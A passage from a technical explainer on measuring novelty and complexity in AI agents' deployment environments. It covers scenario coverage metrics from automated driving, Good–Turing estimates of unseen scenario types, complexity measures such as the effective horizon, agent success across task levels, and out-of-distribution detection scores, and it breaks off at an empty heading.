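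Jang attributes the tie between the models to the small number of cities, and ran simulations to see how many cities a fair test would need. The simulated crash rates followed the learned similarity by construction, so the simulations can show how large a test should be but provide no evidence that the similarity predicts real crashes. With four cities and 648 crashes, the learned similarity typically beat the exchangeable model by 1.65 points, but it showed no advantage in about a quarter of the simulated datasets. On the real data it trailed by about two points, a worse result than in at least three-quarters of the simulated datasets. With 40 crashes per city, the learned similarity needed about twelve cities to beat raw street features in 80% of runs.

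Even a successful test of this kind would not measure novelty, because Waymo had already driven more than three million miles in each of the four cities by June 2025. The test would show whether similar cities have similar crash rates, but an operator entering Boston wants to know how the system will do in its first weeks on unfamiliar streets. Data for a larger test may arrive soon. The regulator's file already contains Waymo crashes from nine other markets, including Miami, Dallas and Washington, but Waymo's mileage table for June 2026 covers only Atlanta among them.

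## How much of the deployment setting the test scenarios cover

Unlike a single distance between two environments, scenario coverage can show an engineer which situations are missing from the training and test data, because it starts from a list of the situations the agent should handle. Most of the methods come from automated driving. The result depends on the list as much as on the data, so writing the list is much of the work.

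### From an ODD to a list of combinations

An ODD often starts as a short description. To measure coverage, engineers break it into attributes and give each attribute a few values. For the warehouse robot, lighting could be bright, normal, dim, flickering or off, and aisle traffic could be none, other robots, forklifts, people on foot or a mixture. Engineers divide continuous quantities such as speed into ranges.

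The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with five values each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, and testing one a minute would take more than 18 years. Carmakers often organise the possibilities in classification trees, but *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that a complex ODD needs more general structures than trees.

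A common compromise is pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values from two different attributes to appear together in at least one test. Ten attributes with five values each form 45 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them. Covering them all takes at least 25 tests, because any two attributes have 25 combinations and a test can include only one of them. A standard arrangement does it in 50 tests.

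Pairwise testing can miss failures that need three particular conditions at once. Suppose the robot slides when it carries a full load on a smooth ramp, but stops in time with a full load on smooth, flat concrete, with a full load on a rough ramp, and with a light load on a smooth ramp. Those three successful tests cover every pair of the conditions that cause the failure, but don't reveal it. There are 15,000 combinations of three values, and 50 tests can include at most 6,000 of them, so at least 60% go untested. A pair also counts as covered after one test, even if the robot fails under those conditions one time in ten.

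### Finding scenarios in recorded driving

Engineers can choose which combinations to test in a simulator, but with recorded driving they first have to find out what the recording contains. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) describes a drive as a continuous series of scenarios that may overlap. For example, the car ahead may brake while another car overtakes. The paper groups scenarios into categories by what the ego vehicle (the one whose viewpoint the analysis takes) and the vehicles around it are doing. In a cut-in, the ego vehicle keeps its lane while another vehicle moves into the space in front of it.

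De Gelder and colleagues ask separately whether the collected scenarios include everything relevant in the operational design domain (ODD) and whether they account for everything relevant in the driving data. The second check matters because an event that fits no category would otherwise go unnoticed.

To answer the question about the ODD, they attach tags to scenarios, such as "truck" or "slower vehicle", and count the scenarios in each category that carry each tag. If this count is *N* and the engineer wants *n* examples, coverage is the average of

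min(*n*, *N*) / *n*

over every pairing of a tag with a category. An engineer who wants 10 cut-ins with a truck nearby and has 7 gets 0.7 for that pairing. For the question about the driving data, they have three metrics, based on moments in time and on nearby vehicles.

They tried all four metrics on HighD, a collection of drone recordings from six sites on German motorways with more than 40,000 km of driving. They treated each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, which ranged in size from 102,308 examples of driving behind a vehicle at a steady speed to 819 of merging into an occupied lane.

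| Metric | What it measures | Result on HighD |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | How fully the scenarios supply *n* examples of each tag in each category | 100% for *n* = 10 |
| Time | Share of moments that belong to at least one scenario | About 75% |
| Actors | Share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in a scenario | 100% only for vehicles in the same lane, at most 10 m ahead |
| Actors over time | Share of their time nearby for which those vehicles play a main part | Almost the same for vehicles ahead in the same lane, generally a little lower for others |

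The 100% score for tags came from 18 tags and a modest target of 10 examples. With a target of 100, the published counts give about 97%, and nine of the 180 pairings fall short. In four of those nine, the ego vehicle and a neighbour both change lanes. These cases are probably among the more dangerous, but they barely lower an average over 180 pairings. None of the tags describes the weather, the light or the road, so a recording made entirely in sunshine could also score 100%.

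Changing the categories can raise the score without any new driving. A quarter of the moments in HighD fitted none of the ten categories, and adding one for "no vehicle in front" brings coverage over time to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories as broad as "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" could also reach 100%, but would leave out everything the other vehicles did. Covering all the driving data in useful detail takes many categories, some of them rare, which makes it harder to find examples of every tag in every category. De Gelder and colleagues leave the choice of suitable targets to future work.

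### Situations that could occur but did not

An engineer planning more tests needs to know which situations are missing. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) generates a list of these missing situations from a tree of features. The tree distinguishes junctions, single-lane roads and multi-lane roads, and adds further features under each where they make sense, so lane changes appear only under multi-lane roads. Logical formulas determine which features are present in each segment of a recording. For example, a segment counts as a junction if the car is in one for at least 80% of the recorded moments.

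Each permitted combination of features is a scenario class. Three independent yes-or-no features, such as a left turn, oncoming traffic and a crossing pedestrian, give eight classes. A recording that contains only one class covers 12.5% of them, and the software can list the other seven.

Schallau and colleagues recorded 100 five-minute runs in a driving simulator and analysed them from the viewpoint of every vehicle, which gave 113,767 segments. Coverage was 100% for a classification tree limited to roads, lanes and signs, 72% for one limited to other road users, and 48% for the two together. It was 26% for the full tree, which also included weather and time of day. More driving would fill the gaps only slowly, because 15 of the 175 classes observed with the tree combining roads and other road users accounted for three-quarters of all segments.

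The full tree left 3,702 classes unobserved, too many to examine one by one, so Schallau and colleagues looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. They found five. The tree identifies missing combinations, but a person has to judge which ones are realistic. A yield sign never occurred with heavy traffic because the three simulated maps had only one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road. This combination could be routine in another town. Overtaking never occurred with a red light either, but an engineer might reasonably decide that this gap matters less.

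### Labelling scenes from a real fleet

Schallau and colleagues' formulas use the exact position of every road user, which a simulator supplies but real sensors only estimate. People can label real recordings, but they need 10 to 15 minutes per scene. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to label scenes faster. The labels are 68 types of traffic conflict, such as rear-end conflicts and turns across another vehicle's path, which they took from a study of human driving.

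Yildiz and colleagues collected 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from a fleet of automated vehicles. A mostly automatic tool designed by experts labelled 10,000 of them. The team used 8,000 of these to train a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to output yes or no for each type of conflict. This model then labelled the other 80,000 scenes. SCOUT learned to reproduce that model's labels from numbers the vehicle's perception software already computes, so it doesn't need to process the video again.

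Yildiz and colleagues tested both models on the remaining 2,000 scenes. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of reported conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts reported. A perfect model scores 1. The vision-language model scored 0.84 and took 69.4 seconds, while SCOUT scored 0.80 and took 7.3 seconds. SCOUT did worst on conflicts with turning vehicles, missing 28% of them. The reference labels came mostly from an automatic tool, so the scores partly measure agreement with that tool.

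A few false detections can make a missing type of conflict look covered. If SCOUT wrongly reported that type in one scene in 1,000, it would report about 90 examples in 90,000 scenes that contained none. A person should therefore check the scenes SCOUT reports for each rare type.

Yildiz, Schallau, de Gelder and their colleagues showed that engineers can measure coverage, but they did not compare it with an agent's failures, so their results are not evidence that low coverage predicts failure.

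### Coverage of a list and completeness of the list

Coverage is the share of listed situation types that appear in the data. The list is complete if it includes every type of situation the agent will meet. A list that omits ramps can have 100% coverage, and coverage will stay at 100% when the robot moves to a building full of ramps.

ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers who follow it try to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. But according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for generating such scenarios, the standard doesn't provide a way to measure the size of that set.

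An engineer can test completeness by calculating how much data is needed to find every type of scenario above a certain frequency. If a type makes up a share *p* of all scenarios, the probability that it never appears in *n* independent observations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. They therefore need about 3,000 observations for a 95% chance of finding a type that occurs once in 1,000.

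In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to whole catalogues of scenario categories. They trained a neural network to sort scenarios from the HighD dataset into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then simulated how many scenarios it would take to have a 95% chance of seeing every category, plus a hypothetical extra one that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios. It took 3,853 scenarios with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. The same 9,841 training scenarios were therefore enough for 64 categories but not for 128 or 253. The researchers had also balanced the data so that about two-thirds of the scenarios led to lane changes, so the category frequencies don't match those of ordinary motorway traffic.

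This method accounts for only one unknown type, but there may be many. A thousand types that each occur once in 100,000 scenarios together make up 1% of the scenarios an agent meets, and a sample of 10,000 would miss about 90% of those types. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that when there are this many rare triggers of failure, finding enough of them before deployment may cost too much.

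### The Good–Turing estimate

An operator therefore needs the combined probability of the types that have not yet appeared. The Good–Turing method estimates it from only the number of observations and the number of singletons, which are types that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose an engineer shuffles *n* recorded scenarios. The chance that the last one is a singleton, meaning that no other recorded scenario shares its type, is the number of singletons divided by *n*. If the scenarios are independent draws from the same source, the next scenario drawn has almost the same chance of being a new type.

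The same result follows from the probabilities. If type *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of singletons is Σ *n pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by *n* gives

Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is exactly the chance that one more scenario is new after *n* − 1 observations. The engineer has *n* observations, so the exponent should be *n*. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, but by no more than 1/*n*, a bound that Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) give in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*.

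If 50 scenario types appeared exactly once in 10,000 observations, the chance that the next scenario is of an unseen type is about 0.5%. If another 20 types appeared exactly twice, Rajaraman and colleagues' formula gives a typical error of about 0.1 percentage points for this estimate. At 1,000 scenarios a day, a robot would encounter about five of unseen types on its first day.

Software testers can use the same estimate when they feed large numbers of generated inputs to a program. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each path through the program's code as a type. Twelve hours into a test of an image-processing library, 447 paths had appeared only once in 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day, 95 paths had appeared only once in 125 million inputs, and the estimated chance was below 1 in a million.

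The estimate is much less reliable for small samples. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) describes a language model that answered the same question 15 times. Three answers appeared only once, which gives an estimate of 20%. One more singleton would have raised it to 27%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 13%. If there are no singletons, the estimate is zero, although rare types may well remain unseen.

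A new type of scenario may also be harmless. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that risk depends on how often hazardous scenarios occur and how much harm they cause, as well as how many there are. Developers can count types of failure instead of types of scenario, and some use the rate at which they discover new dangerous scenarios as a release criterion.

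Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a method for counting failures in this way. A developer who recalculates the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low enough will sometimes stop because of luck. To account for this, their method sets an upper limit on the probability of an unseen type of failure that, with a chosen level of confidence, holds at every check. On records of real sessions with coding agents, it gave tighter limits than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checks.

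### When the next scenario comes from another site

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next scenario comes from the same source as the earlier ones, and a new site breaks this assumption. If the old warehouse had no ramps and a fifth of the scenarios in the new one involve ramps, the chance of an unseen type is at least 20%, even if the estimate from the old data is lower. Böhme similarly warns that in software testing the estimate applies only to inputs that the testing tool can generate, and most such tools never change the operating system or the date. Li and colleagues extend their method to tests whose mix of tasks differs from the mix in deployment, but the developer has to know how the two differ.

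Observations from a single site may not be independent either. Schallau and colleagues' 1,104 hours of driving data came from little more than eight hours of simulated traffic, viewed from every vehicle. If five vehicles encounter the same rare event, it counts five times and is no longer a singleton, so the estimate is too low.

A short recording from the new site gives a better answer. Suppose a cart records 200 representative scenarios there, and 14 are of types absent from the training data. Then about 7% of scenarios at the new site are of new types, and the engineer can examine those 14. If none of the 200 are of new types, the share is probably below 1.5%, by the same 3/*n* rule. Unlike the Good–Turing estimate from the old site, this share measures novelty relative to the agent's training experience.

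### An attribute list for a software agent

Driving has standard lists of attributes, such as road types and weather conditions, but software agents need different ones. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending ODDs to AI systems in general, with a basic set of categories that each organisation can add to. *OS Agents* (2025), a survey of agents that operate computers, describes them by their environment, what they can observe and what actions they can take. A list for the travel-booking agent could start from these categories, plus the people and programs that use the same website.

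| Part of the environment | Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | Page design | Familiar, redesigned, partly hidden by a pop-up |
| What it can do | Permissions | Search only, search and book, book and refund |
| How the website responds | Result of a click | Success, delay, error message, expired login |
| Who else acts | Other customers | None, one who takes the last seat during the booking |

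The screen doesn't show everything that can affect an agent's results. Böhme includes among a program's inputs its configuration, the values it receives from the operating system and the order in which parallel tasks run. An agent may see the same booking page twice and get different results because another program has changed a setting.

Developers can list more of what an agent may encounter when its scope is narrow. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes domain-specific agents from general-purpose ones. An airline's support agent may have access only to reservation tools, such as ticket lookup and refunds. Its developers can list each tool, the inputs it accepts and the results it returns, then test combinations such as a refund request where the ticket lookup times out. A general-purpose agent that controls the screen, keyboard and mouse can open any program,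 and nobody can list the inputs and results for every program.

Free text is difficult to cover with test scenarios, even for a narrow agent. Two customer emails may have the same language, length and topic, even though one includes an instruction to send a refund to a stranger's account. A developer can add an attribute for hostile instructions, but a few values can't represent every way of wording one.

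Counting types of failure, as Li and colleagues do, avoids having to list attributes, but the developer still has to decide when two failures are of the same type. Li and colleagues suggest, for example, treating a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not prevent it. If the developer counts wrong dates, wrong airports and wrong passengers as separate types instead of treating every wrong booking as one type, the same test sessions may contain more singletons and so give a higher estimate.

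## Measures of environment complexity

Distance and coverage measure how a deployment environment differs from an agent's training experience, but not the environment's complexity, or how demanding it is. A warehouse robot may have trained through a hundred evening rushes, with forklifts and people crossing every aisle, and still make most of its mistakes during the rush. An empty annexe with green walls is easy for the same robot, even though it is new. Researchers therefore measure complexity as well.

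### Size, sparsity and diversity

The most general framework comes from researchers in SAIL-ON, DARPA's programme on novelty. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) divides complexity into an intrinsic part, which doesn't depend on the agent, and an extrinsic part, which does.

Intrinsic complexity includes everything in the environment (objects, other agents, relations and rules) and, separately, the possible paths to completing the task. A busy street contains thousands of objects, but they hardly matter to a car that only has to move forward one metre. A boulder in a maze adds an object but makes the task easier if it blocks a wrong turning. Extrinsic complexity covers the agent's goals, plans and skills, and how its performance is scored. A rock in the path is trivial for a bulldozer robot but not for a robot vacuum cleaner.

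Doctor and colleagues propose three kinds of measure and pose an intrinsic and an extrinsic question for each.

| Measure | Intrinsic question | Extrinsic question | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | How big is the problem? | How many decisions does success take? | Logarithm of the number of states or action sequences |
| Sparsity | How thinly spread is the useful information? | What share of attempts succeed? | Share of action sequences that succeed |
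| Diversity | How hard is the information to summarise? | How hard is it to tell good choices from bad ones? | Entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, over the probabilities *p* of different values |

One example is an underwater vehicle whose planning software worked in a simulator, where sensor readings changed only when the surroundings did. At sea, noise kept changing the readings, so the software kept replanning. The developers solved the problem by simplifying the readings before the planner used them. They might have caught it earlier by comparing the diversity of the two environments.

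### CartPole scored step by step

Doctor and colleagues apply all three measures to CartPole, the pole-balancing task. To count the states of a continuously moving system, they divide each quantity into steps. They allow 100 cart positions, 10 cart speeds, 100 pole angles and 10 rates of rotation, which makes 10⁶ states and a score of 6. With two actions and up to 100 moves, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible action sequences, which gives a score of 30.

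The sparsity estimate is based on the finding that the pole falls after about nine pushes in the same direction. It treats each push as a step to one side that a push the other way cancels, and gives the share of 200-push sequences that stay within that limit. The diversity estimate uses 20,000 samples taken under random actions. It sorts each observed quantity into 256 bins and adds up the entropies.

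Researchers compared standard CartPole with two variants. One raises gravity from 9.8 to 250 metres per second squared, which adds no states or actions and so leaves the dimensionality unchanged. The other is three-dimensional, with a cart that moves in two directions and a ball moving around it.

| Measure | Standard CartPole | Strong gravity | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| States (log₁₀) | 6 | 6 | 24 |
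| Action sequences (log₁₀) | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Share of sequences that succeed | 0.117 | 0.112 | 0.054 |
| Entropy of observations | 20.6 | 17.6 | 100.0 |

All the measures rate the three-dimensional version as more complex, as expected. Strong gravity cuts the average performance of a standard learning agent by about half, but it barely changes the share of successful sequences and lowers the entropy. The sparsity estimate probably doesn't reflect the added difficulty because it is calculated as if opposite pushes cancel. In reality, a leaning pole keeps falling after a push the other way, and falls faster under strong gravity.

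The scores also depend on how finely the engineer divides each quantity. With 1,000 cart positions and 1,000 pole angles, the same cart would score 8 instead of 6. Doctor and colleagues call the choice of precision somewhat arbitrary. They also leave open whether tasks in a more complex environment are always harder or only harder on average.

Another measure is the smallest number of layers a neural network needs to balance the pole for a given time. This number does change with gravity, since networks trained under one gravity and tested under a stronger one needed more layers. However, an engineer has to train many agents to find it, and it doesn't separate the difficulty of the new setting from the effect of its novelty.

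### Ways to succeed before and after a change

A more direct approach is to compare the ways of succeeding at a task before and after a change. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) uses the example of a four-by-four grid in which an agent travels from one corner to the opposite one by moving only down or right. There are 20 such routes, and burning tiles block some of them. The paper defines complexity as the share of routes blocked, so a grid with six open routes scores 0.7. In that grid, an agent will still succeed every time if the route it has learned is open, and will fail if it is blocked.

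Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, also consider how far the solutions have moved. A solution is a sequence of actions that completes the task. If *P* is the set of solutions in the old world and *P′* the set in the changed one, the distance for solutions of the same length is

[(|*P*| − |*P′*|) + Σ *d*] / max(|*P*|, |*P′*|),

where |*P*| is the number of solutions in *P*. They pair solutions from the old world with their nearest counterparts in the new one, and *d* is the difference between the actions in a pair, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then combine the distances for all lengths.

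Suppose a level of *Angry Birds* has 10 winning shots before a change and six after it, and each of the six pairs differs by 0.1. The distance is (4 + 0.6)/10 = 0.46. Nikonova and colleagues class a change as hard if the distance is above 0.3, medium if between 0 and 0.3, and easy if zero or negative, which can happen when the change creates more ways to win.

Researchers tested the measure by making 12 changes to a clone of *Angry Birds*. They let 50 random agents play for 100 episodes to collect solutions with and without each change, and used the distances to predict difficulty. They then ran agents designed to cope with novelty on more than 1,000 levels per change.

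| Predicted difficulty | Number of changes | Average pass rate after the change | Average effect on pass rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 39.5% | −1 |
| Medium | 5 | 38.7% | −11 |
| Hard | 3 | 22.1% | −19 |

The pass rate fell as predicted difficulty rose, though it was almost the same for easy and medium changes. Across the 12 changes, the correlation between distance and the effect on pass rate is −0.70. It weakens to −0.26 without two extreme cases, one that lowered pass rates by 35 points and one that raised them by 20. Nikonova and colleagues attribute the wrong predictions to random variation or too few sampled levels, and expect more sampling to help.

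The formula lets new solutions make up for lost ones, a weakness that more sampling would not fix. Suppose a change replaces 10 winning shots with 20 different ones, and each pair differs by 0.5. The distance is (−10 + 5)/20 = −0.25, so the change counts as easy, but an agent that repeats its old shots loses every time. The measure is therefore better suited to agents that can search for new solutions than to agents with fixed behavior.

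This measure also requires a way to recognise success and to try random actions in both worlds. For a new warehouse, that means a simulator, which will have the wrong friction if nobody knows that the floor is slippery. Random sampling works only when success takes few actions. An agent that clicks at random will almost never book a flight, which leaves no solutions to compare.

### The effective horizon

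In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and researchers would like to predict which environments will defeat it. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, based a measure on a simple procedure. At each step of an episode, the procedure tries every possible sequence of the next *k* actions. After each sequence it acts at random until the episode ends, repeats this *m* times and averages the total reward. It then chooses the first action of the best sequence. The effective horizon is

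*H* = min (*k* + log_A *m_k*),

where the minimum runs over all depths *k*, *A* is the number of available actions, and *m_k* is the smallest number of repetitions that gives the procedure at least an even chance of finding the best policy.

Suppose a robot has four actions. If looking one action ahead takes 64 (4³) repetitions, the sum is 1 + 3 = 4. If looking two ahead takes only four (4¹), the sum is 2 + 1 = 3, and *H* is 3 if no other depth gives a smaller sum. For an episode of *T* steps with *A* available actions, the procedure needs *T*²*A*^*H* steps of experience, which is 160,000 for this robot when *T* is 50. In the worst case, where only one exact sequence of 50 actions earns a reward, a learner could need about 3 × 10³¹ steps.

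The effective horizon depends on how informative the rewards are. It is short if every correct action adds to the reward, even if the agent receives the total only at the end of the episode. It is nearly as long as the episode if the agent is rewarded only for one exact sequence of actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the effective horizon for 155 simulated games and grid worlds and ran two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps in each. PPO found the best policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117. The learning time calculated from the effective horizon predicted which environments each algorithm would solve, with an AUROC of 0.92 for both. The best of the older measures they tested reached 0.78 for PPO and 0.88 for DQN.

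This is strong evidence about whether an agent can learn in an environment, but not about whether an already trained agent will work there. A robot might quickly learn to brake earlier on a slippery floor but still skid throughout its first morning. Laidlaw and colleagues come closer to what an operator needs to know when they replace the random actions with those of a policy trained elsewhere. They report that the new value predicts how much that policy speeds up learning.

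The calculation also requires a complete table of the environment's states and transitions, which for some of the games meant over 100 million states. It leaves out generalisation, which means applying what worked in one state to similar ones. The original version applies only where the same action in the same state always has the same result, but *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends it to environments that involve chance.

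Policy-optimal information capacity does not require a table of states. In *Policy Information Capacity*, Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021) run many randomly generated controllers and calculate how much knowing the controller reveals about whether an episode will go well. If half the controllers always succeed and the rest always fail, the capacity is one bit, and a learner can easily tell good controllers from bad ones. The capacity is zero if every controller succeeds half the time by luck. Across 12 simulated control tasks, it correlated at 0.81 with the average scores of many learning algorithms. But it describes the task at the start of training, and Furuta and colleagues warn that it may mislead about later stages.

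The complexity of the training environment also affects how well an agent performs in a new one. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model in one of four simulated environments at a time and tested it in the others. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, prepared the model better for a simulated science laboratory than training on household tasks did, although the household tasks look more like laboratory work. Sokoban had longer observations and needed somewhat harder planning than the household tasks.

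Four environments are too few to show which property caused the difference, so Liu and colleagues also added irrelevant details to the training observations without changing the tasks. This improved performance in unseen environments. An agent trained in a richer environment may therefore perform better in a new one than the distance between the two would lead us to expect.

### Counting the steps in a piece of work

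Many language-model agents do office or software work, where nobody can list every state. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers of simulated environments set complexity either by structure, such as the number of conditions and permissions, or by how well strong models and people perform.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) measures the complexity of tasks in 43 benchmarks, using the available recordings of agents attempting them. An automatic procedure groups the clicks and keystrokes in each recording into steps with a purpose, such as adjusting the title fonts of a presentation, then groups those steps into larger tasks. A task's complexity is the number of these smallest steps it contains. Opening a menu on a dictionary website is at level 1, correcting a script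 after inspecting a data file is at level 7, and implementing a reinforcement-learning algorithm is at level 14.

To check the scale, Wang and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of tasks from adjacent levels and had it judge whether the higher-level task was more complex. Its judgments matched the scale in 82.6% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scale orders tasks fairly well, but some placements look odd. For example, retrieving the documentation for a programming interface is at level 6, while writing functions to load and prepare three datasets is at level 4.

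Because the steps come from recordings, an agent that gets lost may make a task look more complex than it is. That would also exaggerate how strongly complexity predicts failure, since lost agents fail more often. The step count leaves out how much the steps depend on one another and how much the surroundings change during the work. Wang and colleagues say both are hard to estimate from task descriptions.

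They then define an agent's autonomy level as

max {*k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H*},

where SR(*k*) is the agent's success rate on tasks of complexity *k*, and *H* is now the success rate the user requires. This is a measure of ability, whereas the five user-role levels described earlier concern permission. It also depends on success falling steadily as complexity rises. An agent that succeeds on 90%, 85%, 60% and 82% of tasks at levels 1 to 4 has a level of 4 for a target of 80%, even though it fails 40% of the time at level 3. A cautious operator would stop at level 2.

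If a task is above an agent's level, Wang and colleagues recommend splitting it into simpler ones. This helps most if a person checks each part, because five parts that each independently succeed 95% of the time will all succeed only 77% of the time.

Success also falls as tasks get longer in other benchmarks. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 82.3 on tasks with one turn to 51.2 on tasks with seven, and from 78.2 with one available tool to 62.3 with seven. But the same increase in complexity affects some agents more than others. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) measured how well six web agents found a target among similar items. When the number of plausible wrong items rose from one to three, the two strongest agents lost about 10% of their earlier success rate, while the other four lost between 26% and 49%. An operator therefore needs a separate success curve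 for each agent. For many kinds of work there is too little data to draw one, because the benchmarks contain few tasks above level 6 outside computing, business and office work.

### The same tasks among more files

A level measured on benchmarks is useful for deployment only if it holds where the agent will work. Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, did not use workflow levels, but they tested this assumption by keeping the tasks fixed and changing the information available to agents. They rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from a real company's donated records, and two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events there. In some runs, agents received only the files an expert had selected for the task, as in many benchmarks. In others, they could see everything an employee in that job could see. For four of the tasks, that meant 775 files, while the experts typically selected about nine.

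| Agent | Criteria met with selected files | Criteria met with all the employee's files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 79.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.7% | 59.7% |
| All three | 76.7% | 68.0% |

With a target success rate of 80%, Claude Opus 5 would qualify for these tasks on the benchmark version but narrowly miss in the fuller environment. The overall difference of 8.7 points is an example of an adaptation gap, the drop in success when an environment changes but remains solvable. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from only eight tasks, and its 95% interval is 1.0 to 15.6 points.

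The extra files made the evidence harder to find, but did not make the agents worse at using it. Agents read the necessary evidence for 90.4% of criteria with the selected files and 72.8% with all the files. When they had read it, they met 82.7% of criteria with the selected files and 84.2% with all the files. They also opened files and records 28.6 times per run with all the files, compared with 15.2 with the selected ones. By a step count from these runs, the same tasks would probably be rated more complex with all the files, but an operator can get this count only by running the agent in the new environment.

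The operator also can't simply subtract nine points from every benchmark result, because the effect of selecting files varies by task. The selected files raised the pass rate by 27 points on an audit of a supplier change, but lowered it by 13 points on a task about defending a validation. Replacing one expert's selection with the other's changed the pass rate on the same task by an average of 6.6 points, so an agent's measured level depends partly on who prepared the benchmark. Hua and Lian changed only the files, so their result doesn't show how much more an agent might lose in a company with different software, permissions or colleagues.

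## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Distance, coverage and complexity describe a deployment environment as a whole, whereas a novelty detector checks each input while the agent works. For the warehouse robot, the detector scores each camera image for novelty and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The robot can then stop or call for help.

The engineer usually has only familiar images when choosing the threshold. With 1,000 familiar images that the robot's software didn't learn from, the engineer can set the threshold just below the 50th-highest score, so that the detector flags 5% of familiar images. Nobody knows how many novel images the detector will catch until some arrive, so researchers test detectors on images from other collections. They often report the share of novel images that the detector misses at this threshold. Many papers call this the false-positive rate at 95%,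 although it swaps the roles of familiar and novel images in the measure of that name defined earlier. "Miss rate" is a clearer name. A detector that scored images at random would miss 95% of novel images.

### Confidence and energy

The simplest scores use the output of a classifier, a model that sorts images into classes such as shelf, pallet and person. For each class *k* it produces a number *f_k*, called a logit, which is higher if the evidence for that class is stronger. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

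*p_k* = exp(*f_k*) / Σ exp(*f_j*),

where the sum runs over all classes. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these, and serves as the classifier's confidence in its answer. A low MSP suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

The energy score uses the same logits without converting them to probabilities:

*E* = −log Σ exp(*f_j*).

Energy is low if the evidence for at least one class is strong, and high if it is weak for all of them. Suppose the three logits are 9, 6 and 5 for one image and 4, 1 and 0 for another. The MSP is 0.94 for both, because it depends only on the differences between logits. The energy is −9.1 for the first and −4.1 for the second, so only the energy score marks the second image as less familiar. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example in which a classifier's MSP was 1.00 for a familiar image and 0.99 for a photograph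 of a house number, which fit none of its classes. The energies differed more, at −11.19 and −7.11.

### Mahalanobis distance

Other detectors use the features that a network extracts from an image before it calculates the logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed scoring an image by the Mahalanobis distance from its features to those of the nearest known class. The squared distance is

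min (*z* − *μ_c*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ_c*),

where *z* is the list of the image's features, *μ_c* is the average list for class *c*, and the minimum runs over all classes. The covariance matrix *Σ* records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. Dividing by it means that a departure counts for more in a feature that rarely varies.

Suppose a network has two features that vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Pallets average (10, 5) and trolleys average (20, 5).

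| New image | Features | Straight-line distance to pallets | Squared Mahalanobis distance to pallets | Squared Mahalanobis distance to trolleys | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (14, 5) | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| B | (10, 7) | 2 | 16 | 41 | 16 |

Image B's squared Mahalanobis distance from the pallets is (10 − 10)²/2² + (7 − 5)²/0.5² = 16. Image B is closer to the pallets than image A is in straight-line distance, but it is much less familiar by Mahalanobis distance because pallets vary very little in the second feature.

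### Likelihood under a generative model

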